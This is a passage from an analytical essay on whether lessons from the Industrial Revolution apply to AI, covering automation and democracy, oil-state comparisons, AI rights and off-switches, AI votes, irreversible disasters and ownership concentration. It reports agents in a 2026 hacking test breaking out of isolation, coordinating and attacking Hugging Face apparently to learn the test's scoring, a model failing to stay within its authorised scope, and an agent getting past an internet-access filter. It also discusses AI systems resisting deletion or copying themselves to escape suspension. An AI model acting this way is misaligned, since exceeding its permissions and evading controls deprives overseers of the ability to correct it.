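Garfinkel thinks automation could reverse most of these changes. Strikes and refusals to fight would no longer hurt the elite, and automated police could control protests. Most people might depend on welfare payments and demand far more redistribution, while the rich would gain nothing from educating them. He describes the present as a period between industrialisation and widespread automation in which conditions happen to suit democracy. He estimated that if people and states still exist in a thousand years, there is about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies than today.

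Carles Boix argues that during industrialisation, democracy spread most easily once workers were both needed and fairly prosperous. If he is right, elections could come under strain well before machines do everything, because AI might first push many people back into badly paid work.

### How automation could weaken democracy

Boix is more hopeful about rich countries in his own work on AI. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix 2021) distinguishes full automation, in which the owners of capital receive all the income from production, from partial automation, in which companies still need highly skilled people. Boix thinks partial automation is more likely. It would raise average incomes but widen the gap between skilled workers and everyone else.

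Boix expects elections to correct some of the damage. If AI impoverishes many voters, politicians who ignore them lose office, and their successors can spend more on education or redistribute income. Wealth should help too, because an extra pound of tax matters less to someone who is very rich. He counted 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, in 1996 dollars, and none were in countries above $10,000.

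That record is less reassuring than it looks. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although Hungary was well above Boix's threshold. More importantly, nearly every rich democracy in his data got its income from the work of educated people, so the data can't show whether wealth would protect democracy if most income came from machines.

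Boix also warns that elections correct problems only if politicians answer to voters. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10% to 15% of the money in federal election campaigns until the early 1990s, but 40% in 2012. He is more pessimistic about poorer countries. Many of them attract factories because wages are low, and companies that use robots could move production back to rich countries, where their customers are. Losing these factories would leave their governments with more angry citizens and less money to help them.

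Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, examines a worse outcome, an extreme he considers unlikely but possible. He argues that even very unequal societies have depended on cooperation between classes. A feudal lord needed peasants, clerks and blacksmiths to grow his food and run his estate. Capable robots would make the rich much less dependent on anyone else. The rich would then have no material interest in public schools, hospitals or a basic income, and they might live so separately that they lost any feeling of shared nationality.

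His most concrete example is a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and uses the profits to hire cooks, cleaners and gardeners, and the state taxes the company, the wages and the purchases. With advanced AI, the family might convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and do its housework. The family would then sell nothing, so the state would lose the transactions it now taxes.

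The example exaggerates how easily the rich could escape taxation. No single family could make advanced chips, mine every metal and defend its own land, so it would still have to trade. Governments also taxed land for centuries before they taxed wages or profits, and they could tax a robot's owner in the same way. But someone has to enforce a tax, so taxing the rich would still depend on who controls the police and the army.

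Carvalho has better evidence for his argument about surveillance. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced further unrest. Such tools can weaken a protest movement long before robots replace workers.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of the evidence, von Knebel (2026) argues that armed revolt played a smaller part. He thinks governments shared power mainly because they needed large armies and educated workers, and because growing equality made redistribution less alarming. He points out that countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, yet the rebels of 2011 needed NATO aircraft to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

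Gun ownership is a poor test of the theory of revolt, though, because crowds and strikes have often overthrown governments without many guns. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Such campaigns tend to succeed when soldiers and officials stop obeying the government. With automated soldiers, even peaceful protesters could no longer hope that the army would disobey.

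Von Knebel describes an economic and a military route to dictatorship. On the economic route, inequality makes elections more expensive for the rich while machines make workers less useful to them. On the military route, rulers stop needing citizens as soldiers and can repress them more easily. He also thinks AI could help dictatorships by processing enough information to run an economy well, which Soviet planners could not do. He acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data, so other causes could explain many of the patterns he relies on.

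### The comparison with oil states

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even without a coup or an AI rebellion. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, that incentive weakens. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, which can use its profits to lobby for laws that favour further automation. People can end up with little control even if each decision looks sensible.

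Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine concentrate on incentives in "The Intelligence Curse", also published in 2025. They compare AI with the "resource curse", the tendency for people in some resource-rich countries to be poor and badly governed. A government funded by oil can neglect its citizens' schools and businesses because it does not need their taxes. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies with powerful AI would have the same reason to neglect people. They recommend spreading AI widely and building tools that make people more productive, so that the powerful still need them.

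Kuwait illustrates the danger. It is among the richest countries in the region and has had an elected assembly for most of the time since 1963, but in May 2024 the emir suspended the assembly for up to four years. Oil provides most of the government's revenue, so he did not need the assembly to approve taxes on ordinary Kuwaitis. Citizens still receive generous public services, much like the poor in the example who get payments but no vote.

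Researchers disagree about whether oil itself weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports were less democratic than others with similar incomes. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that growing oil wealth had not generally made them more authoritarian. Many oil states in the Middle East were monarchies before anyone found oil there, which may explain part of the difference Ross found.

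Norway is the usual exception. All Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913, more than half a century before the country discovered its first large oil field in 1969. The government taxes profits from oil and gas at 78%, puts its petroleum revenue into a public investment fund, and normally plans to spend no more than about 3% of the fund's value a year. Norwegians still change governments by voting, which shows that a large income from something other than labour does not have to destroy democracy.

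Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, when oil was already its main export, and lost its democracy within about half a century. The contrast with Norway suggests that a country does better if courts, parties and honest officials are in place before the money arrives. Rich democracies already have all three as AI develops. Norway's democracy survived its new oil wealth, but oil did not replace Norwegian workers. Most adults there have jobs, pay taxes and could strike, so Norway is poor evidence that democracy can survive without valuable human labour.

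Goldstein and Salib draw another objection to the comparison from the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi, who wrote in 1987 that a "rentier state" must live mainly on money from abroad that only a few of its people help to produce. They argue that if citizens owned AI systems and paid tax on the profits, the government would still depend on those citizens, who could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike today.

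The strength of this reply depends on how many people own AI. Ordinary citizens' refusal to cooperate might matter if they own voting shares, but if a few families or companies own nearly everything, the government depends on them instead. Boix suggests giving every child some capital and letting them spend only what it earns. This would spread ownership, but small shareholders with no say in how a company runs could not shut it down.

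### The case that liberal societies would adapt

Goldstein and Salib think that predictions of disempowerment repeat a mistake Karl Marx made. Marx correctly saw that industrialisation was pushing down wages and concentrating wealth, and concluded that capitalism would end in crisis. But industrial countries responded with redistribution, welfare states and rules for markets. Wages are now far higher than in his time and power is more widely spread. Nobody in 1850 could have predicted these responses in detail, so the fact that we can't describe the right response to AI is weak evidence that there won't be one.

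The comparison is a fair warning against extending a trend indefinitely. It is less reassuring, because workers won many of those reforms through strikes, unions and votes while employers and governments needed workers. If AI removes that need, it also removes part of the reason Marx was wrong. Some industrial countries also became fascist or communist before, or instead of, becoming stable democracies.

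Besides history, Goldstein and Salib examine the main reasons economists favour markets and ask whether AI would remove them. Prices bring together knowledge that no planner has, including preferences that people can't put into words and reveal only when they choose what to buy. AI could help a planner process this information, but the planner would still need people's real choices to obtain it. When competition works and buyers know what they are getting, markets also let people trade until no one can gain without making someone else worse off. Markets also reward companies that invent better products.

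These points answer part of von Knebel's worry about AI planners. They are much weaker as a defence of democracy, because a dictator can use markets too, as China's leaders have since the late 1970s. Goldstein and Salib therefore need separate arguments for elections.

Political scientists led by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued in 2003 that leaders spend money in whatever way most cheaply keeps their supporters loyal. On this view, leaders who need many supporters have more reason to provide public goods, such as clean air or scientific research, which many people can benefit from at once. Suppose a government has £1 billion to spend. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers and officials can give each of them £1 million. An elected leader who needs ten million voters could give each of them only £100. If the same money would pay for a vaccine programme worth £200 to every citizen, the elected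 leader wins more support by providing it.

This calculation holds whether or not voters have jobs, so it is a good answer to the claim that an elected government would lose interest in people who don't work. But it also gives the leader a motive to escape elections, since a leader who needs only 1,000 supporters is much harder to remove than one who needs ten million. Strikes, disobedient soldiers and lost tax revenue have helped stop leaders from escaping elections, and automation could weaken all three.

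Elections also correct mistakes, because voters can remove a government when they notice things going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this will become more valuable as the future becomes less predictable, especially if longer lives would otherwise keep bad rulers in power. They are probably right about its value to society, which gives citizens a reason to defend elections. But it doesn't give a ruler who benefits from a mistake any reason to hold an election.

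Goldstein and Salib expect voters who lose their jobs to demand redistribution, and this is the most convincing part of their case. Mass unemployment caused by AI would hurt most of the electorate, including educated people who are used to influencing politics. If voters received enough of the new wealth, they would remain the main customers of the AI economy, and companies would have to keep making what people want. Even if one private company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government to tax it heavily or take it over.

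This requires a government that can enforce its decision. A company that ran the country's power grid, payments and weapons could make that very difficult. The chances are better if voters pass such laws early, while companies still need human workers and the police and army are made up of people.

If elections failed, leaders might still have to fear revolt. Goldstein and Salib cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that technology could make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. A government might then have more to fear from its citizens than it does now, and more reason to make them promises they can trust. In the earlier example, that would raise the poor's chance of forcing a change well above 5%. But terrorists could get such weapons as easily as people who want the vote, and a frightened government might respond with more surveillance. Bostrom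 considered extensive surveillance as one way to deal with the danger.

AI systems that replaced a ruler's soldiers and officials might also have goals of their own. Goldstein and Salib suggest that poor AI agents could want redistribution, just as poor workers did, and could threaten to withhold their cooperation. This would constrain the ruler but not necessarily help people. In 1832 the middle class joined the campaign for reform and won the vote, while most of the workers who had marched with them got nothing. AI agents could likewise accept a deal that left humans out, and AI systems that always obeyed the ruler would not bargain at all.

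## In what respects is AI unlike anything in those revolutions?

AI may spread faster than steam did and replace more kinds of work, but those are differences of degree. Four other differences make AI harder to compare with the machines of 1760 to 1840. AI systems can act on their own, some of them might one day have a claim to political rights, some mistakes with them could be impossible to correct, and a few very large companies have owned the leading systems from the start. Each difference undermines some lessons from the past but not others.

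### Machines that can act

A power loom had no aims. It could injure a child or put a weaver out of work, but only because an owner had installed it and kept it running. Developers call an AI system an "agent" when it pursues a goal through steps nobody laid out for it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) uses a definition from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, which requires an agent to be good at solving problems, have ways to change its surroundings, and have goals stable enough to guide how it uses both. The definition does not require consciousness. A chess program is good at solving problems and has a stable goal, but it can affect only a chessboard.

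Events in 2026 made control of such systems a practical problem. In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

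Nineteenth-century factory law was based on the idea that governments could control machines by controlling their owners. Inspectors fined mill owners, who could stop their machines. This approach fails if the owner doesn't know what the machine is doing. For example, OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July.

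But owners still decide which systems to build and how much to spend on safety, so fines and liability remain useful. Bengio has proposed going further by building a "Scientist AI" that would be very good at solving problems but have few ways to act and few lasting goals. That would make it more like a loom, though companies that want work done without supervision may prefer to buy agents.

### States and corporations as earlier artificial agents

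AI may not be the first artificial agent. Runciman (2023) argues in *The Handover* that people have lived with such agents for centuries, as modern states and corporations. These can outlive their members and carry out decisions that no single member made. They have enormous power and no conscience. Thomas Hobbes compared the state to an automaton at the start of *Leviathan* (1651). Runciman calls the transformation that states and corporations helped bring about the "First Singularity", with AI as a possible second.

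He thinks modern states resemble machines more than ancient Rome did, because people can reproduce their design elsewhere. Similar institutions have made Denmark and South Korea prosperous, though the two countries have little else in common.

According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0*, Runciman argues that people began surrendering freedom to these agents in the seventeenth century, and that the process sped up during the Industrial Revolution. That fits the British state better than British companies. Families and partnerships owned most early cotton mills. Until 1825 the law made it difficult to form a company with tradable shares, and Parliament made limited liability generally available only in 1855. Corporations mattered more for canals and railways.

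In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, Runciman said that if killer robots ever destroyed humanity, it would be because people had lost control of states and corporations. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Sam Altman, and Runciman took this as a sign that a company's internal structure matters as much as its algorithms. Blake Smith, who reviewed Runciman's book, draws from it the more hopeful conclusion that states and corporations will also be the best means of restraining AI.

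Runciman's comparison draws on long experience of controlling powerful artificial agents through constitutions, audits and courts, which the history of looms does not offer. However, most of these controls work through the people inside the organisation, whom a court can imprison and who can refuse an illegal order, as Fisher pointed out. An AI agent has no such people inside it, and it can be copied far faster than a company can add staff. This experience supports putting outside checks on AI agents, but it gives little reason to expect the existing checks to work.

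### Could an AI system have rights?

AI raises the question of whether to recognise a machine as a natural person, which nobody in 1800 had to consider for a steam engine. Alexander and Simon contrast natural persons, such as human beings, whose basic rights a state recognises but may not revoke, with corporations, which governments create and can dissolve. The law already treats corporations as persons that can own property and make contracts, so giving an AI the same status would be a fairly small legal change. Recognising one as a natural person would be a much larger step.

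One argument for taking that step is about political fairness. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind like an adult human's. Laws and company policies govern her life, but she cannot vote, own property or even express political views, because her maker doesn't want to annoy its customers. American colonists made a similar complaint about Parliament. The argument depends on the assumption that Emma's mind is like a person's.

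In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that Emma might be a person even if she can't feel anything, though many philosophers would first want to know whether she can. They start from the American philosopher John Rawls, who based equal citizenship on the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that neither ability requires feelings. They also object to making citizenship depend on a test of inner experience, since people disagree about what such experience is and no human could prove to everyone's satisfaction that they have it.

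A more practical argument is that AI systems with rights might cooperate better. Alexander and Simon suggest that a system that expects people to delete it whenever they like has a reason to resist them, and that legal protection would give it something to lose by breaking the law. No one knows whether real systems would respond this way.

Opponents of AI rights, including Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, worry that such rights would make it harder to justify shutting down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply by distinguishing an off-switch from a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends a system but saves its weights (the numbers produced by training) and current state, so it can resume later. American law already permits quarantine, involuntary commitment and pretrial detention when public safety requires them and officials follow a fair procedure. Suspending an AI would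 similarly restrict its liberty without ending its existence.

This answer is good for a short suspension but weaker for a long one, because a system that nobody ever restarts is no better off than a deleted one. Fair procedures also take time, and a fast-moving system might copy itself elsewhere before a hearing. Alexander and Simon could allow emergency suspension with a hearing afterwards. They also think a system that people could never get to behave morally would probably not qualify as a person, so rights would not protect the most dangerous machines.

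Other objections concern priorities and tradition. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) argues that the debate distracts from the harm existing AI does to people, especially marginalised groups. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) predicts opposition from religions and cultures that reserve basic rights for humans, but still favours a legal route to recognising advanced systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for limited rights, such as holding property and making contracts, but warns that some rights could help AI systems take power gradually and legally.

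Alexander and Simon don't think current AI systems qualify as persons, and neither do Howells-Whitaker and Lazar. The past exclusion of women and enslaved people is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a group lacks the necessary abilities, but it is not evidence that AI has them.

### Voters who can copy themselves

"One person, one vote" works partly because nobody can manufacture adult voters. A child takes 18 years to reach voting age and may then vote differently from its parents. AI voters would be cheap to produce and easy to make loyal, which is why Goldstein and Salib want limits on them.

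Suppose 30 million people vote and one party wins by 16 million to 14 million. If every AI also had a vote, the losing party could reverse the result by running just over 2 million copies of an AI that would vote for it. If each copy cost £5 to run for long enough to register and vote, reversing the result would cost about £10 million.

A cap on the AI share of the vote would keep people in the majority. With 30 million human votes and a cap of 10%, all the AI votes together would count as 3.33 million. If there were a billion AIs, each would have one three-hundredth of a vote. But a party with the whole AI bloc behind it could win with just over 44% of the human vote. AIs could also still gain influence within the bloc by copying themselves. If 600 AIs supported one party and 400 supported another, the smaller group could double itself to 800 and take control of the bloc.

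Goldstein and Salib mention another possible rule, requiring copies to vary at random in their political views. Nobody could then rely on the votes of the copies they had made. AIs could still outnumber people, so the rule would have to accompany a cap or a limit on copying.

Officials would also need to know what counts as one AI. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that artificial persons might split into identical duplicates, merge again or return to an earlier saved version. Alexander and Simon see a similar problem with today's language models, because one model runs as a vast number of brief, overlapping conversations. They think identity would be easier to establish for a robot that does all its thinking on its own hardware and has no backup. A government could restrict voting to such robots and count them, but a rich owner could still build them faster than anyone can raise a child.

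Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that accepting artificial persons would not mean giving them the same rights as human beings, because the two would live such different lives. The history of the franchise partly supports this. Parliament often neglected the interests of people without a vote, and it could do the same to an AI with interests of its own. But equal votes were a workable remedy in 1918 because the new voters could not copy themselves before the next election, as AIs might.

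### Errors that nobody can correct

Industrial societies made many terrible mistakes and corrected some of them. After a series of boiler explosions, mill owners and engineers in Manchester set up an association in 1854 to inspect boilers, and in 1882 Parliament provided for official inquiries into explosions. London's smog of December 1952 killed at least 4,000 people, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. Child labour in cotton mills took decades to bring under control.

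Correcting a mistake in this way requires survivors who can work out what went wrong and still have the power to change it. When a boiler exploded, it killed people in one mill, and the owners of other mills could learn from it. An AI system that helped someone release a sufficiently deadly disease might leave too few survivors to do the same. Under lock-in, people could understand the mistake but would no longer have the power to correct it.

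A good safety record is little evidence about the risk of an unrecoverable disaster. Nobody knows the real risk from AI, but suppose that each new generation has a 1% chance of causing such a disaster. The chance of getting through *n* generations safely is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 82% for 20 generations and 61% for 50. After 20 safe generations, people might reasonably feel confident, yet the chance of disaster over the next 30 would still be 26%.

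Goldstein and Salib respond to the argument about lock-in by questioning who would carry it out. In a well-known 2022 analysis, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman assume a single "dominant institution" with unchallenged military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, divided powers and individual rights all help to prevent one. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create one.

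They are right that better technology is not enough for lock-in. However, a dominant institution could arise without agreement if a government or company used AI to seize power. History makes this harder to rule out, because nobody in the past had AI. Their answer also does little to reduce the risk of a sudden catastrophe such as an engineered disease.

A list of past upheavals could never include one that ended humanity, because no one would be left to compile it. This limits the comfort Makrehchi can take from the way societies adapted to earlier upheavals. One of his examples, the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492), also counts against him. He writes that evolving states and markets absorbed it, but disease and conquest killed most of the indigenous people of the Americas, and many of their societies never recovered.

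Sceptics have better evidence in the behaviour of AI companies. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning that left everyone able to respond, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. But OpenAI had not solved the problem. In September, an agent in another training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access.

The slow reforms of the nineteenth century remain a fair precedent for dealing with biased hiring software, faulty products and most job losses, because these harms leave people able to vote, sue and try again. That precedent does not apply to a disaster that makes reform impossible.

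### Who owns the technology at the start?

Early cotton spinning was open to people with little money. A small jenny cost about 70 shillings, less than a month's pay for a handloom weaver in a good year. A mill on Arkwright's model cost roughly £3,000, which no weaver could afford but a group of merchants could. Other manufacturers rented a floor in someone else's mill.

Arkwright tried to control the cotton industry through his patents and charged for licences. His spinning patent expired in 1783, and in 1785 a court cancelled a later patent on machines that prepared the cotton. Samuel Crompton never patented his mule, and when he surveyed the industry in 1811, mules held about nine-tenths of the spindles he counted. Hundreds of firms were spinning cotton by then.

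Developing the most advanced AI takes more capital than any partnership of merchants could raise. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Much of this goes into data centres for AI, though some pays for warehouses and ordinary computing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies of this size.

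But knowledge spreads much faster now. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and it took 21 years from Arkwright's first patent for Samuel Slater to start a successful mill in America. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. The gap in ability was still large in September 2026, though. Xiaomi reported a score of 46 for its leading open model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

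Competition might spread control more widely. Goldstein and Salib think early dominance often fades, and neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel leads its industry today. An owner who holds back a valuable resource gives others a reason to invent substitutes, and governments can break up companies that become too powerful. Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880, but its share had fallen to less than two-thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up.

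That took about three decades. AI companies can use their models to develop the next ones, whereas Standard Oil could not use its oil to find better ways of refining it. If this gives the leader a growing advantage, rivals may never catch up. Open models reach a given level soon after the leading models do, which suggests that the leader doesn't have such an advantage yet.

Goldstein and Salib describe four possible patterns of ownership: a single government system, a handful of competing companies, many cheap models that are nearly as good as the best, and AI agents that own themselves. The market in late 2026 is between the second and third. Even if open models keep up with the best ones, running a million copies takes a million copies' worth of chips, so control of computing power could stay concentrated after control of the software has spread.

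British cotton, with its hundreds of small firms, is therefore a better guide to the businesses that use AI, where entry is cheap, than to the companies developing frontier AI. The history of Standard Oil is also relevant because it shows that a dominant company can lose its position if rivals can enter the market and the government is strong enough to act.

### Do other comparisons fit better?

Nuclear weapons, electricity and the printing press each resemble AI more closely than the steam engine does on at least one of these points.

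| Comparison | Where it fits AI | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A single failure could be catastrophic, and very few had them at first | They need rare materials, wait for an order and have no everyday use |
| Electricity | It has thousands of uses and large suppliers that governments can regulate | Current has no goals, and most failures are local and temporary |
| Printing press | Copies are cheap, and nobody can recall them once they spread | A press prints what people give it and does nothing more |

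Lewis suggested to Runciman that nuclear weapons offered the right model for AI because treaties restrain them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and the number has never come near that. But governments limited their spread largely by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips, the nearest equivalent, are needed to train a leading AI model but not to copy one.

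A nuclear weapon also depends on people to launch it. In September 1983 Soviet computers reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Runciman warns that states may want to automate such decisions because a machine will not hesitate, which makes their threats more believable.

Electricity is the best of the three comparisons on ownership. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of America's privately owned electricity industry. Congress passed a law in 1935 to break up the largest groups, while state regulators set prices and required local suppliers to serve everyone in their area. Governments could make AI companies offer their models on similar terms. This would help a small business that needs access to a model, but it would not stop an AI agent from going beyond its instructions.

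Open models are the kind of AI most like the printing press. By 1500, more than 200 European towns had presses. The papacy issued its first general index of forbidden books in 1559, a century after Gutenberg, and printers in Protestant cities could ignore it. A government that tried to withdraw an open model after millions of downloads would face a similar problem.

An AI system could ask for a vote, which no technology of those revolutions could do. The nearest precedents are two legal changes, the extension of the vote to more people and the invention of the corporation.

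### Combining the comparisons

Since no single comparison fits, Makrehchi uses three: nuclear technology for AI's risks, the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for the way it spreads. He observes that in each wave of computing, a few companies made the technology and a great many people used it, while open-source software limited those companies' power. He concludes that governments can manage AI's typical effects with familiar tools such as audits and liability. For rare, extreme dangers, he recommends stricter measures, including staged release, independent audits and kill-switches.

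The combination is useful because it allows different policies for different AI systems. A translation program doesn't need the same controls as a system that can design diseases. The comparison with computing also explains better than the comparison with cotton why AI can have so many users and so few leading producers.

The speed of AI's spread is a less convincing difference. Makrehchi notes that the internet took 25 years to reach about half the world by 2018, whereas AI reached hundreds of millions of people within a year or two. Those people already had phones and internet connections, so they needed no new equipment to try it. The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they rely on it.

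More seriously, the three comparisons can lead to opposite policies. Makrehchi uses the nuclear comparison to support export controls on sensitive capabilities, and the computing comparison to support investment in open models, which anyone can take across a border. He gives no rule for choosing between them. His distinction between typical effects and extreme dangers doesn't provide one, because one customer may use a model to write advertisements while another uses the same model to search for weaknesses in computer networks.

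One possible rule is to prefer the choice that can be reversed. A developer can release a closed model a year later, but nobody can take back a model that has been released openly. This favours caution about releasing the most dangerous capabilities, but not every model, because a few companies that keep control for long enough could also become impossible to dislodge.
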